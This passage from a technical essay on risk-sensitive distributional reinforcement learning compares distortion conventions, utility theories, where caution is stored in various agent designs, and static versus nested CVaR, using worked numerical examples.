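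CVaR is by far the strictest of these rules for the common loss, but the Wang transform is stricter than CVaR for the rare loss. A designer who worries mainly about rare disasters might therefore prefer Wang, provided the critic has learned the far tail accurately.

### A trap in the conventions

In all the formulas above, β acts on sampled levels. Many authors instead define a distortion that acts on cumulative probabilities, and the two functions are inverses of each other. Substituting u = β(τ) into the definition of the distorted value gives

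Q_β(s,a) = ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(u) dg(u), where g = β⁻¹

The function g takes the true probability of doing no better than some outcome and returns the probability that the rule uses instead. For the risky action, g(0.2) is the weight w. When β lowers levels, g raises cumulative probabilities. For CVaR, β(τ) = ητ and g(u) = min(u/η, 1).

The IQN paper mixes up β and its inverse g. Its sampling formula uses β as described here, but it also gives the distorted value as ∫ F⁻¹(τ) dβ(τ), which is correct only with g in place of β. For CVaR at level 0.25, this integral equals a quarter of the mean, which is 1.5 for the risky action and 1 for the safe one, so an agent that used it would choose the risky action. The paper also says that concave distortions are risk-averse and convex ones risk-seeking, which is true of g but not of β. For example, the Wang transform with a negative η is risk-averse, as the paper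 correctly notes, but its β is convex.

*DSAC* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an algorithm for continuous control tasks, uses the other convention consistently. Its Wang transform has the same formula, but because it acts on cumulative probabilities, a positive parameter makes the agent cautious. Copying η = −0.75 from IQN code into DSAC code would create a risk-seeking agent that values the risky action at about 8.9. To compute a distorted value, *DSAC* either applies g⁻¹ to evenly weighted levels or keeps the levels unchanged and multiplies each quantile by the slope of g. The second method is useful for CPW, whose inverse has no simple formula.

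Defining the function in terms of costs can add to the confusion. Liu and colleagues distort the probability that a cost is at least some amount. A high cost is a low return, so their function plays the same role as g, although its definition looks different.

For CPW, the choice of convention reverses the rule's effect on extreme outcomes. The formula comes from *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992). Tversky and Kahneman asked 25 graduate students to choose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts. The typical student valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at only $78. They concluded that people give too much weight to low probabilities and too little to moderate and high ones. Their function therefore gives extreme outcomes more weight, whereas applying the same formula to sampled levels, as IQN does, gives them less.

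There is even a third possibility. Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, distorts the probability of receiving an outcome or anything better, and he shows that a function φ used in this way corresponds to 1 − φ(1 − p) when applied from the bottom. With η = 0.71, the three readings of CPW give different values for the risky action:

| What the formula acts on | Weight on the loss | Value | Choice |
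|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled levels | 0.14 | 7.3 | risky |
| Probability of an outcome or worse | 0.25 | 4.9 | risky |
| Probability of an outcome or better | 0.32 | 3.6 | safe |

You can quickly catch most such mistakes by checking that a risk-averse rule values the risky action below its mean of 6 and the safe action at exactly 4.

None of the three readings reproduces the full psychological theory. Tversky and Kahneman estimated separate weighting functions for gains and losses, with median parameters of 0.61 and 0.69. (Dabney and colleagues attribute the value 0.71 to a 1996 study by Wu and Gonzalez, while Ma and colleagues attribute it to Tversky and Kahneman.) The theory also counts losses about 2.25 times as heavily as gains of the same size. With these median estimates, the risky action is worth about as much as a sure gain of 0.2, mainly because of the aversion to losses, which an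 agent that uses only the weighting function leaves out.

The formula is also unreliable for rare disasters. Tversky and Kahneman found that it fitted probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95 reasonably well, but warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them.

### Reweighting probabilities or bending outcomes

Economists studied both ways of modelling caution long before anyone applied them to learned critics. Forethought's proposal uses expected utility, the older of the two. The agent converts each outcome z into a utility u(z) and averages the utilities using the true probabilities, so its caution comes from the shape of u.

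Wakker describes a common unease about this explanation. The shape of a utility function seems to describe how much someone values money, whereas caution seems to concern how they treat probabilities. A natural alternative is to transform each outcome's probability separately and leave the outcomes unchanged, but this can make an agent prefer a plainly worse gamble.

Suppose the transformation squares every probability. A gamble that pays 10.01 or 10 with equal chances is then worth 0.25 × 10.01 + 0.25 × 10, or about 5. If the better prize falls to 10, the two outcomes merge into one with probability 1 and the value rises to 10, so the agent prefers the gamble with the reduced prize.

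The remedy is to transform cumulative probabilities and weight each outcome by the difference between neighbouring transformed values. The weights then always add up to 1, and lowering a prize can never raise the value of a gamble. Quiggin introduced this approach in *A theory of anticipated utility* (1982). Economists now usually call it rank-dependent utility because an outcome's weight depends on its rank from worst to best. *The axiomatic basis of anticipated utility* (1994) resolved doubts about the mathematics with a minor change to Quiggin's axioms.

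The quantile method has the same protection built in. If one action's quantiles are at least as high as another's at every level, they are also at least as high at every distorted level, so no choice of β can reverse the ranking.

Quiggin's theory allows both a distortion of probabilities and a utility function. In 1987 Menahem Yaari published a purer version, the dual theory of choice, in which outcomes keep their face value and only the probabilities change. According to a summary by the Experimental Economics Center (2006), preferences that satisfy Yaari's axioms rank gambles by

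∫₀¹ f(G(t)) dt

where G(t) is the probability of receiving more than t, f is a non-decreasing function and the payments lie between 0 and 1. Up to the choice of convention, this is the distorted value Q_β.

Yaari's theory differs from expected utility in one central axiom. Expected utility assumes independence, meaning that an agent that prefers gamble X to gamble Y should still prefer X when both are mixed with the same chance of a third gamble. Yaari replaced this with a condition on combining payoffs, under which the agent should still prefer X when the quantiles of X and Y are each averaged with those of a third gamble, using the same weights. A distortion rule satisfies this condition because it averages quantiles, but it can violate independence, which can lead to worse outcomes over a sequence of choices.

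### Utility rules on the same critic

A distributional critic doesn't commit its designer to either theory. To rank actions by expected utility, the agent leaves the sampled levels undistorted and applies the utility function to the network's outputs:

E[u(Z(s,a))] ≈ (1/K) Σₖ u(Z_τₖ(s,a))

For example, let u(z) = 1 − e^(−0.1z). The risky action's average utility is about 0.16 and the safe action's is about 0.33, so the agent takes the safe action. The agent could also combine both adjustments by applying u to the distorted quantiles, which gives rank-dependent utility.

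Distortion rules and utility functions can lead to different actions, although Dabney and colleagues describe the two approaches as fundamentally equivalent. Multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies every distorted value by ten, so an agent using CVaR or any other distortion rule makes the same choice as before. An agent with a utility function like Forethought's may change its choice, as the earlier comparison with CVaR showed.

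A designer who wants caution to grow with the stakes therefore needs an expected-utility rule, which can use the same critic. For a robot, though, a distortion may be easier to specify, because the designer can choose how much of the lower tail should count without deciding what each additional unit of reward is worth.

A utility function may apply to total wealth, but the critic predicts only the return still to come. In that case the agent has to add the wealth it already holds to each predicted return before applying the utility function, which may change its choice. With an exponential utility, adding a fixed amount to every return doesn't change the ranking of actions, so the agent can skip this step. It can also skip it with distortion rules, since adding 100 to every return adds 100 to every distorted value.

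The critic can also work with rules outside both theories. Ma and colleagues also use mean-semideviation, which subtracts a multiple of the typical shortfall below the mean. The risky action's loss is 16 below its mean of 6 and has probability 0.2, so its semideviation is √(0.2 × 16²), or about 7.2. The agent prefers the safe action if the multiple exceeds about 0.28.

A designer still has to decide how cautious the agent should be. Liu and colleagues try to infer this from a person's choices. Their method starts with a finite list of candidate distortions, asks the person to choose between pairs of gambles, and updates the probability of each candidate after every answer. It allows for careless or inconsistent answers. They prove that some pair of gambles can distinguish any two distortions that are not multiples of each other, and that the method approaches the correct candidate at a roughly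 exponential rate as the number of questions grows. The running example could serve as one of these questions. Someone who follows the Wang transform would take the risky action at η = −0.2 and the safe one at η = −0.75, so their answer would help distinguish those two settings. It would not help distinguish Wang at −0.75 from CVaR at 0.25, since both favour the safe action.

### The experiment on six Atari games

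Dabney and colleagues tested several distortions on Asterix, Assault, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert and Space Invaders, the six games they had already used to choose the network's design. They compared the ordinary risk-neutral agent with agents that used CPW at 0.71, a risk-seeking Wang transform with η = 1.5, and two risk-averse rules, the stricter of which was CVaR at level 0.1. They judged every agent by its average game score, whatever rule it followed.

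The risk-seeking agent never did better than the risk-neutral one and did significantly worse on three of the six games, although the researchers had expected that a risk-seeking rule might help an agent explore. Both risk-averse agents scored much higher than the risk-neutral agent on Asterix and Assault. CVaR at 0.1 lost some performance on Q*bert and Space Invaders, which suggests that too much caution can lower scores. CPW performed almost the same as the risk-neutral rule, which may be because it removes weight from both tails, so its effects partly cancel when good and bad extremes are similar.

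No rule can beat a perfect risk-neutral agent on average return, so it is surprising that cautious agents scored higher on average. Either the risk-neutral agent had not found the best policy, or its goal differed from the score. The goal did differ, because the agents learned from discounted returns while the reported scores were undiscounted. Dabney and colleagues left the question open but guessed that risk aversion encourages an agent to stay alive longer, which raises scores in many games. Discounting reduces the weight an agent gives to points it could earn by surviving, and a cautious rule might partly compensate for that.

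The experiment therefore shows that a risk rule can change what an agent achieves, but it provides little evidence that the agents were cautious. An agent could raise its average score by doing better in good games without improving in its worst ones. Measuring caution would have required comparing something like the average score over the worst tenth of games.

The experiment also did not isolate the effect of the rule at decision time. Each agent used its distortion throughout training, so the cautious agents had different experiences and learned different critics. A cleaner test would train one critic, freeze it and change only β.

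## Where different designs store the caution

If an agent's caution comes only from its risk rule, an engineer who replaces CVaR with the mean should get exactly the agent that risk-neutral training would have produced. Most of the published designs described here fail this test because the rule usually influences training too, either through the critic's targets or through a second network that learns to choose actions. Some of the caution therefore remains in the weights after the rule is replaced.

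### The stop-or-go example

The choice between the safe and the risky action can't reveal the difference, because no decision follows it. Suppose the agent must first decide whether to stop or continue. Stopping gives a reward of 3 and ends the task. Continuing gives no immediate reward and leads to the choice between the safe reward of 4 and the gamble. Rewards are not discounted, and the risk measure is CVaR at level 0.25.

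At the later choice, every design should learn the same two return distributions. The return from going on, however, depends on what the agent will do when it gets there:

| Continuation policy | Return from going on | Mean | CVaR at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, takes the gamble | 10 or −10 | 6 | −6 |
| Cautious, takes the safe action | 4 for certain | 4 | 4 |

Both rows are correct predictions, but of different futures. A critic that stores one return distribution per action can hold only one of them.

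### A rule applied only when acting

The cleanest way to keep caution out of the weights is to train the critic as though the agent will always choose by average return. The training target is then

R(s,a) + γ Z(S′, a*), where a* = argmax E[Z(S′,a′)]

This is the usual target in distributional reinforcement learning, which Dabney and colleagues set out before they introduce risk. The risk rule applies only when the agent chooses an action. The target does not depend on the distortion β, so the same data would produce the same weights whether the engineer later chose CVaR, the Wang transform or no distortion.

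The rule can still affect the learned value function through the training data, because a cautious agent gathers different experience from a risk-neutral one. Fully separating the rule from the value function therefore also requires data that the rule does not influence, such as a fixed dataset or experience gathered by a separate exploration policy.

Removing the rule from this design makes the agent exactly risk-neutral. It compares 3 with an average of 6, goes on, and takes the gamble.

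The problem arises while the agent is using the rule. The critic predicts that going on leads to the gamble, whose CVaR is −6, so the agent stops and collects 3. If it had gone on, the same rule would have chosen the safe action, and the agent would have collected 4. The agent misjudged what it would do later, and since both amounts are certain, no attitude to risk can justify its choice.

The loss can be much larger than 1. With this critic, the agent stops whenever the reward for stopping is above −6, so it would accept a guaranteed loss of 5 to avoid a path on which it would have gained 4 by following its own rule.

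Full separation has no drawback in one-off decisions, or where the cautious and risk-neutral policies would make the same later choices. An agent with a model of its environment could also look ahead, apply the rule to the simulated later choice and find that it would take the safe action. This solves the stop-or-go problem without changing any weights. In a longer task, the agent still makes the false assumption about choices beyond the last simulated step, and it must compute more before each decision.

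### Naive and sophisticated choosers

The theory of dynamic choice studies agents whose preferences may change between making a plan and carrying it out. A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and assumes it will follow that plan. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will do later and picks the best present action given that prediction. For example, a naive shopper buys a large box of chocolates, planning to eat one a day, but finishes the box that night. A sophisticated shopper with the same weakness predicts this and buys a small box.

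An agent with a fully separate rule resembles the naive chooser but makes a different mistake. The naive chooser expects its later self to share its present preferences. In the stop-or-go example, a naive chooser that ranks whole plans by CVaR would value going on and then playing safe at 4, choose that plan, and carry it out. The agent with the separate rule stops because its critic's values are based on a risk-neutral successor making the later choice, when the separate rule would actually make it.

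In a variant of the example, the naive and sophisticated choosers act differently. Stopping gives a return of 5. Going on leads to the safe/risky choice with probability 0.25 and otherwise gives a return of 20. At the start, the worst quarter of outcomes from going on is the branch that contains the choice, so the CVaR of going on equals the average return in that branch. This is 6 if the agent will take the risky action and 4 if it will take the safe one. Once the agent reaches the choice, CVaR covers the worst quarter of the outcomes that are still possible, and the safe action has the higher CVaR.

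- The naive chooser goes on, intending to gamble, because 6 is more than 5. If it reaches the choice it plays safe, so the true CVaR of its conduct is 4.
- The sophisticated chooser foresees this and stops, for a certain 5.
- A resolute chooser, which binds itself to its original plan, goes on and gambles if it reaches the choice, for a CVaR of 6.

Here the agent with the separate rule acts like the naive chooser, because a risk-neutral continuation also takes the gamble. Assuming the wrong continuation policy can therefore make an agent too bold as well as too timid. The reversal comes from the difference between static CVaR, which applies to the whole return from the start, and CVaR applied again at each choice.

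Designers can make an agent sophisticated by training its critic on the choices the cautious agent will actually make. In the stop-or-go example, that critic predicts a guaranteed 4 for going on, so the agent goes on and gets 4. But the critic's weights then depend on the agent's decision rule.

### The rule inside the training target

In the original IQN agent, the training target uses the next action with the highest distorted value. Dabney and colleagues use the same policy to act in the environment, so the distortion affects both the critic's targets and the data it trains on.

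In the update for going on, the targets at levels 0.1 and 0.6 are both 4, because the rule selects the safe action at the later choice. If the target selected the next action by its mean instead, they would be −10 and 10. After many updates with the rule in the target, the critic's estimate for going on is 4 at every level, so its output for that action doesn't show that a gamble was available.

The distortion affects the target only through the choice of the next action. The quantile levels are still uniform, so the critic learns the true returns of a cautious policy. If the target levels also came from the lower tail, each update would copy a pessimistic version of the next step's returns into the current step, and the pessimism would build up over the sequence, as in nested CVaR.

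Since the returns themselves are undistorted, it is easy to conclude that the caution has not reached the weights. Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, draw this conclusion about a closely related method. Their agent ranks actions by

U(s,a) = α E[Z(s,a)] + (1 − α) R_ρ[Z(s,a)]

where R_ρ is a tail measure such as CVaR at level ρ, and α sets the balance between average return and risk. They note that U replaces the mean in two places, when the agent gathers experience and when the algorithm computes its targets. Yet they say that this has no consequence for the return distribution that the algorithm learns, only for the actions derived from it.

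The stop-or-go example contradicts this. With α = 0.5 and CVaR over the worst tenth of outcomes, the gamble scores (6 − 10)/2 = −2 and the safe action scores 4, so the target for going on is 4 with certainty. With α = 1, the agent ranks actions by their means, so the target is the gamble's distribution. The claim holds only if the continuation policy stays fixed, but changing U generally changes that policy.

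If an engineer removes the risk rule from a trained IQN agent and ranks actions by their means, the agent can still act cautiously, because its critic's predictions still assume that later choices will be cautious. In the stop-or-go example, the agent goes on, because 4 is more than 3, and then takes the gamble, as a risk-neutral agent would. But if the reward for stopping were 5 instead of 3, the agent would stop, because its critic predicts only 4 for going on. A risk-neutral agent would still go on, for an average of 6.

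A critic trained to assume risk-neutral actions afterwards estimates returns correctly if the agent chooses actions without the risk measure, but its estimates may be wrong if the agent uses it. The reverse is true of an IQN critic, whose estimates may be wrong if the risk measure is removed.

Smaller adjustments may do no harm. The gamble's CVaR stays below 4 at every level under 2/3, so an engineer could raise the level from 0.25 to 0.5 without changing the later choice, and the critic's prediction for continuing would stay correct. At 0.8, the agent would take the gamble and the prediction would be out of date. In a long task, an engineer can't easily tell how many later choices a new level would reverse. Training the critic further under the new policy would correct its predictions, but the agent would act on outdated ones until then.

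### A distortion that fades during training

Withdrawing the distortion gradually avoids some of this problem. Lyu and Amato (2020), in *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with teams of agents that learn separately. Their distortion was risk-seeking instead of cautious, but it raises the same question of where the distortion ends up.

When several agents learn at once, random exploration by one can spoil a good joint plan. Its teammates get low returns and may abandon actions that would have worked with a competent partner. Earlier methods slowed any update that would lower a value, which left the estimates too high. Lyu and Amato aimed to let the critic learn the actual returns and to give extra weight to high quantiles only when the agent chose an action.

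They used the Wang transform with a positive parameter and a mirror image of CVaR that averages the quantiles above a level η. At η = 0.9, the running example's gamble looks like a certain 10. As η falls to 0, its value returns to 6. (The paper's printed formula for this distortion, 1 − ητ, does not match its description. It gives levels between 1 − η and 1, so lowering η to 0 would leave the agent considering only the best case.)

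The test was a game on a four-by-four grid, where agents earned a reward only by landing on a moving target at the same time. Moves went wrong 30% of the time. Lyu and Amato set η equal to the exploration rate, so the distortion faded as the agents explored less. Over 20 random seeds, both distortions helped the agents reach good joint policies sooner. If the distortion stayed fixed, the agents remained prone to mistaking luck for good coordination, so Lyu and Amato advise reducing it or switching it off late in training.

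The separation is less complete than the paper suggests. In its formula for the training target, the next action still comes from the distorted policy. The formula also draws the quantile levels from the distorted distribution, which would raise the estimates if the program followed it literally. The main experiment combined the distortion with a learning-rate adjustment that temporarily raises the estimates, although the distortion also helped without it.

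Fading the distortion still has a clear advantage over removing it suddenly, because the targets come from an increasingly neutral policy and the critic has time to adjust. By the end, both the rule and the continuation policy are close to neutral. An engineer could in principle phase out a cautious rule in the same way, but this takes further training, so it cannot switch off the caution in a finished agent. Lyu and Amato also did not always remove the distortion entirely. They found a schedule from 0.9 down to 0.4 more suitable, though the differences in performance were small.

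### Caution in a separate actor

IQN calculates a distorted value for every available action. This works for an Atari game with a few joystick positions, but a robot's motor command can take any value in a range. Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021) point out in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* that sampling quantiles for each action is impossible when there are infinitely many actions.

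Actor-critic methods solve this with a second network, the actor, which maps the state to an action. During training, the critic predicts the returns of the actor's chosen action, the risk rule turns the prediction into a score, and the algorithm adjusts the actor's weights to raise that score. After training, the agent needs only the actor.

To see where the caution goes, suppose the agent can stake any fraction x of its resources on the running example's gamble and put the rest into the safe action. Its return is then 4 + 6x with probability 0.8 and 4 − 14x with probability 0.2. The mean and the CVaR at level 0.25 are

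E[Z] = 4 + 2x

CVaR = 4 − 10x

Each extra unit of x raises the mean by 2 but lowers the CVaR by 10. Training on the mean therefore pushes the actor towards x = 1, and training on CVaR pushes it towards x = 0. If the engineer deletes the risk rule after training on CVaR, the actor still outputs 0 in this state, because the rule only had an effect during training.

The risk-sensitive version of Ma and colleagues' DSAC algorithm follows this pattern. Its critic learns the ordinary return distribution of the current actor, and the risk measure appears in the actor's objective. DSAC also gives the actor a bonus for varied behaviour, to encourage exploration. The critic predicts this bonus separately from the rewards, so that the risk measure applies only to the rewards and variation in the bonus does not count as risk.

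The critic in such a method also depends on the risk rule, as an IQN critic does, because it predicts what will happen if the cautious actor keeps choosing the actions. To get a risk-neutral agent, an engineer would have to train a new actor and update the critic as that actor's behaviour changed.

*O-RAAC*, from *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021), stores its caution in a smaller part of the network. The agent learns from a fixed dataset. One part of the actor imitates the behaviour in the data and proposes an action. Another part adds a correction, and only this correction trains on the distorted critic. The critic itself uses uniform quantile levels.

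Deleting the correction would leave an agent that imitates whoever collected the data, rather than a risk-neutral agent. The imitating agent may still be cautious because, as Armengol Urpí and colleagues observe, the data in high-stakes settings usually come from policies that were already safe.

They also tested a version without the imitation part on a simulated car, for which driving fast brought occasional large penalties. They compared it with D4PG, a risk-neutral method, and with WCPG, which also aims at good worst-case returns but approximates the return distribution by a normal distribution:

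| Method | Average return | Average over worst tenth | Steps at risk | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious actor | 48.0 | 48.0 | 0 | 33 |
| WCPG | 79.8 | 15.8 | 13 | 24 |
| D4PG | 79.8 | 15.6 | 13 | 24 |

The cautious actor avoided the penalties altogether, but its average return was about 32 points lower. Each row is a separately trained agent, so the experiment did not test removing the rule from a trained actor. Given the design, though, the car would almost certainly keep driving slowly and not regain the 32 points. WCPG drove like the risk-neutral agent despite its cautious objective.

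Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, separate safety from reward. Their method, WCSAC, has one critic for the average reward and another for the distribution of a safety cost, such as the number of dangerous contacts. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost's CVaR at level α at or below a limit d. Apart from a term that encourages varied actions, the actor trains to maximise

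average reward − κ × CVaR of cost

The safety weight κ rises when the estimated CVaR exceeds d and falls when it is below d. The agent's caution is therefore stored partly in this single learned number and partly in the actor's weights.

In this design, "removing the rule" can mean setting α to 1 or setting κ to 0. When α is 1, CVaR becomes the average cost, so the agent is risk-neutral about costs but still subject to the limit. Setting κ to 0 makes the agent ignore safety entirely. Neither change affects an actor that has already been trained.

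A small game from the paper shows how slight the stored caution can be. A spy carries out 100 missions and chooses a boldness a between 0 and 1. Bolder missions bring more information on average, but every mission leaves traces with a random cost between 0.5a and 1.5a, and the limit on the total cost is 25. If the spy acts with the same boldness every time, a limit on the average total allows a = 0.25. A limit on the average over the worst tenth of totals allows only about 0.238, because the total varies by chance. The actor's caution is just this difference of about 5% in its output. If the risk level is later reset to 1, the spy still acts at 0.238.

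In another version of the game, unproductive spies retire early, which splits the costs into two clusters. Yang and colleagues trained one safety critic that assumed a normal distribution and another based on IQN. At α = 0.1, the actor trained with the normal approximation exceeded the limit, but the one trained with quantiles stayed within it. An actor can therefore learn the critic's errors about the tail along with its caution, and correcting the critic after training would not fix the actor until the actor was retrained.

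### The risk level as an input

Designers can train a single network that takes the risk level as an input, instead of training one actor per level. Choi and colleagues give the level to both the actor and the critic of their navigation robot, and Schneider and colleagues give it to their walking policy.

A critic that receives the risk level as an input can avoid the dilemma in the stop-or-go example because it can make a different prediction at each level. For going on, it should predict a certain return of 4 when the level is 0.25 and the gamble when the level is 1. The agent can therefore be sophisticated at every level, since its predictions at one level don't assume the choices it would make at another.

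The drawback is that all the caution is now in the weights. Deleting the distortion function from the training code would not affect the finished policy. Setting the input to its risk-neutral value would, but only by selecting another learned behaviour. The cautious behaviour would stay in the weights, and other settings could still select it. The effect of the input is also learned. In an IQN agent, an engineer can read the formula for CVaR and know what 0.25 does to a given set of quantiles. Here the engineer has to test whether the network is as cautious as that value is meant to make it.

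### What removing the rule does in each design

The table assumes that the engineer removes the rule from a finished agent and does no further training, except in the row for the faded distortion.

| Design | What the weights contain | What the rule contains | Effect of removing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule applied only when acting | Returns under a risk-neutral continuation | All the caution, if the rule did not affect the data | The agent becomes risk-neutral at once |
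| Rule also in the training target (IQN, Théate and Ernst) | True returns of a cautious continuation | Caution about the present choice | The agent compares means, but undervalues paths that lead to worthwhile gambles |
| Distortion faded during training (Lyu and Amato) | Returns under a continuation that becomes more neutral as the rule fades | A temporary shift in the choice of action | Little changes if the rule has already faded to neutral |
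| Separate actor (DSAC, O-RAAC, WCSAC) | A cautious actor, and a critic that predicts its results | The score used to train the actor | The finished actor behaves as before |
| Risk level as an input | Behaviour for a range of risk levels | The number supplied to the network | Deleting the distortion has no effect, but a neutral input selects the neutral behaviour the network has learned |

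## What a per-step risk rule does over a sequence of choices

An agent that correctly predicts its own cautious choices can still do badly by its own measure of risk. A designer who sets CVaR at level 0.2 probably wants the worst fifth of complete runs to go as well as possible. An agent that reapplies CVaR at every step pursues a different goal, and in some tasks its worst runs are far worse than necessary.

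### Static and nested CVaR

Static CVaR applies the measure once, to the returns of complete runs seen from the start.

Nested CVaR, which Lim and Malik call dynamic, applies the measure at every step, working backwards from the end of the task:

D(s,a) = CVaR_α( R + γ D(S′,A′) )

The term D(S′,A′) is already a CVaR, so the formula replaces the future with a pessimistic summary and then takes the worst fraction of the results.

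Suppose a task allows two independent attempts, each of which fails with probability 0.3, and the return is 1 if either succeeds and 0 otherwise. Both attempts fail with probability 0.09. At level 0.2, the worst fifth of runs therefore includes 0.09 with a return of 0 and 0.11 with a return of 1, so the static CVaR is 0.11/0.2 = 0.55. Under the nested CVaR, the second attempt alone has value 0 because it fails more than a fifth of the time. The first attempt also fails more than a fifth of the time, and failure leads to the second attempt, which has value 0, so the whole task has value 0.

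Nested CVaR can also be too optimistic. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent either a certain 1 or the running example's gamble, which yields 10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. At level 0.5 the gamble's CVaR is 2, so the nested calculation takes the CVaR of an even chance of 1 or 2, which is 1. But the worst half of complete runs includes every loss of 10, so the static CVaR is (0.1 × (−10) + 0.4 × 1)/0.5 = −1.2.

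The nested version is mathematically convenient because it always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, and repeated updates converge. However, Lim and Malik consider it hard to interpret, since its value does not describe any particular fraction of complete runs.

### Why the per-step rule optimises neither

The IQN agent's rule differs from both. Its critic learns the true returns of the cautious policy, and the agent applies CVaR to those returns at each choice. Lim and Malik proved that, in general, this rule does not reach the best policy for either static or nested CVaR, even when a policy that looks only at the current state would be optimal.

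Their third example adds a choice to the two-attempt task. If the first attempt fails, the agent may either make the second attempt or accept a small certain payment, here 0.01. With α = 0.2 and no discounting, its two plans compare as follows:

| Plan if the first attempt fails | Returns seen from the start | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble on the second attempt | 0 with probability 0.09, otherwise 1 | 0.55 | 0 |
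| Take the payment | 0.01 with probability 0.3, otherwise 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Always gambling has the higher static CVaR. But an agent that has just failed compares a second attempt, whose CVaR is 0, with a certain payment of 0.01, and takes the payment. The static CVaR of the plan it ends up following is 0.01.

The per-step rule agrees with nested CVaR here, but the two differ in another of Lim and Malik's examples, in which the agent must choose at the start between a guaranteed 0.01 and a two-stage process with no further choices. With the same numbers, the process has a true CVaR of 0.55 and a nested CVaR of 0. The per-step rule uses the true distribution from the critic and selects the process, whereas nested CVaR selects the guaranteed 0.01.

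The problem in the third example is that the level stays at 0.2 after a failure, so the rule is applied to the worst fifth of the outcomes that remain. The failed branch has a probability of only 0.3, so the worst fifth of all runs makes up two thirds of that branch. The level that matches the original goal is therefore 0.2/0.3, or 2/3, and at that level the second attempt is worth 0.55. An agent that keeps using 0.2 is time-inconsistent, meaning it later rejects a plan it preferred at the start, although it has learned nothing that the plan did not allow for.

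### A threshold that keeps track of past reward

The general formula for CVaR, which maximises over a threshold, suggests a repair. Call that threshold b here, since s is also the state. If b is fixed, the agent only has to minimise its expected shortfall below b. This is an ordinary average, so the usual step-by-step methods apply, provided the agent knows how much of the threshold it still has to earn. In 2011 Bäuerle and Ott proposed adding this amount to the state. After a reward r, the threshold becomes

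b′ = (b − r)/γ

Lim and Malik's version computes the shortfall from the quantiles of a distributional critic:

1. At the start, the agent chooses the action with the highest CVaR and sets b to the α-quantile of that action's return.
2. After each reward, it updates b.
3. It then chooses the action with the smallest expected shortfall below the new b.

During training, the algorithm stores the threshold with each recorded step and uses the same shortfall rule to select the next action in the critic's target.

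In the third example, a critic that has learned the returns of always gambling gives a 0.2-quantile of 1, so the agent starts with b = 1. If the first attempt fails, b stays at 1. The expected shortfall below b is then 0.3 for a second attempt and 0.99 for the payment, so the agent gambles again and achieves the static CVaR of 0.55.

The threshold also changes how cautious the agent is. Suppose the running example's choice, between a certain 4 and the gamble on 10 or −10, comes at the end of a longer task:

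| Reward still needed, b | Shortfall of the safe action | Expected shortfall of the risky action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 0 | 0 | either |
| 2 | 0 | 2.4 | safe |
| 7.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | either |
| 12 | 8 | 6 | risky |

At b = 12, even a win falls short, so the agent maximises its average. At b = 2, the safe action is enough, but the gamble could fall short. At b = −12, the agent is far enough ahead to absorb a loss of 10.

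Good luck lowers b, which first moves the agent from gambling to playing safe and, if the luck continues, leaves it free to gamble again. This reconciles Lim and Malik's claim that an agent can take more risk once it has collected a large reward with the apparently conflicting claim by Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, that it becomes more cautious after favourable events.

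A drawback of static CVaR is that an agent that has fallen far enough behind stops being cautious altogether, because its run is already in the worst fraction of outcomes and it can only raise the average within that fraction. For example, a robot that has already damaged its cargo might drive less carefully for the rest of the trip.

### When the repair works

Lim and Malik's critic stores one return distribution for each state and action, but the best continuation may depend on b. Their guarantee therefore covers tasks whose best policy for static CVaR is unique and depends only on the current state. If the critic already holds the returns of that policy, their procedure will follow it. It is not known whether training reaches those returns from an arbitrary start. It did in small tasks with known solutions, including some whose best policy was not stationary.

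The search could stall in the third example. Lim and Malik describe Bäuerle and Ott's method as alternating between finding the best policy for a fixed threshold and resetting the threshold to that policy's α-quantile. If the agent begins with the cautious plan, whose 0.2-quantile is 0.01, then b = 0.01. The payment then has no shortfall, while the second attempt has an expected shortfall of 0.003. The agent keeps the payment, so the quantile stays at 0.01 and the alternation never finds the plan worth 0.55. A search over all starting thresholds would find it at b = 1.

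Lim and Malik's first test has three successive choices between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a reward with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. With γ = 0.9, the best fixed policy takes the riskier reward every time at CVaR levels above about 0.63. The per-step rule takes the safer reward at the last choice whenever the level is below about 0.83. This rule does not account for independent noise partly cancelling over three rewards, which makes three gambles relatively less risky than one. The threshold method had a higher CVaR than the per-step rule at every level they tested.

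They also trained agents to decide when to exercise stock options, using a price simulator fitted to the share prices of ten large American companies from 2005 to 2015. The threshold method did better than the per-step rule on both simulated prices and real ones from 2016 to 2019, most clearly at low levels. The evidence from real prices is limited because each policy faced only ten episodes per stock, so the worst fifth consists of just two episodes.

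Lim and Malik trained agents on the Atari game Asterix for CVaR at level 0.25, using three random seeds, and evaluated each over 100 episodes. The threshold method gave more concentrated returns than the other agents and a better CVaR overall. The per-step rule did worse than the risk-neutral agent on both the mean and the CVaR. Dabney and colleagues' cautious agents had outscored the risk-neutral one on this game, but on undiscounted scores. Lim and Malik measured discounted returns, which depend mostly on the opening of each game. They also warn that longer training might change the outcome.

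### One policy for every starting level

Another approach updates the risk level at each step. It uses the dual form of CVaR, in which an adversary reweights the possible outcomes to make the average as low as possible, but may not multiply any probability by more than 1/α. If the adversary multiplies the probability of a next state by ξ, the risk level in that state becomes ξα. In the two-attempt task, the adversary puts all the weight on failure, so ξ = 1/0.3 and the level rises from 0.2 to 2/3, as above.

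A level is attractive because it always lies between 0 and 1, whereas a running threshold may take a wide range of values. Chow and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2015 and hoped that a single policy, given the state and the current level, would be optimal for every starting level. In 2023 Hau and colleagues found tasks in which the method returned the wrong policy.

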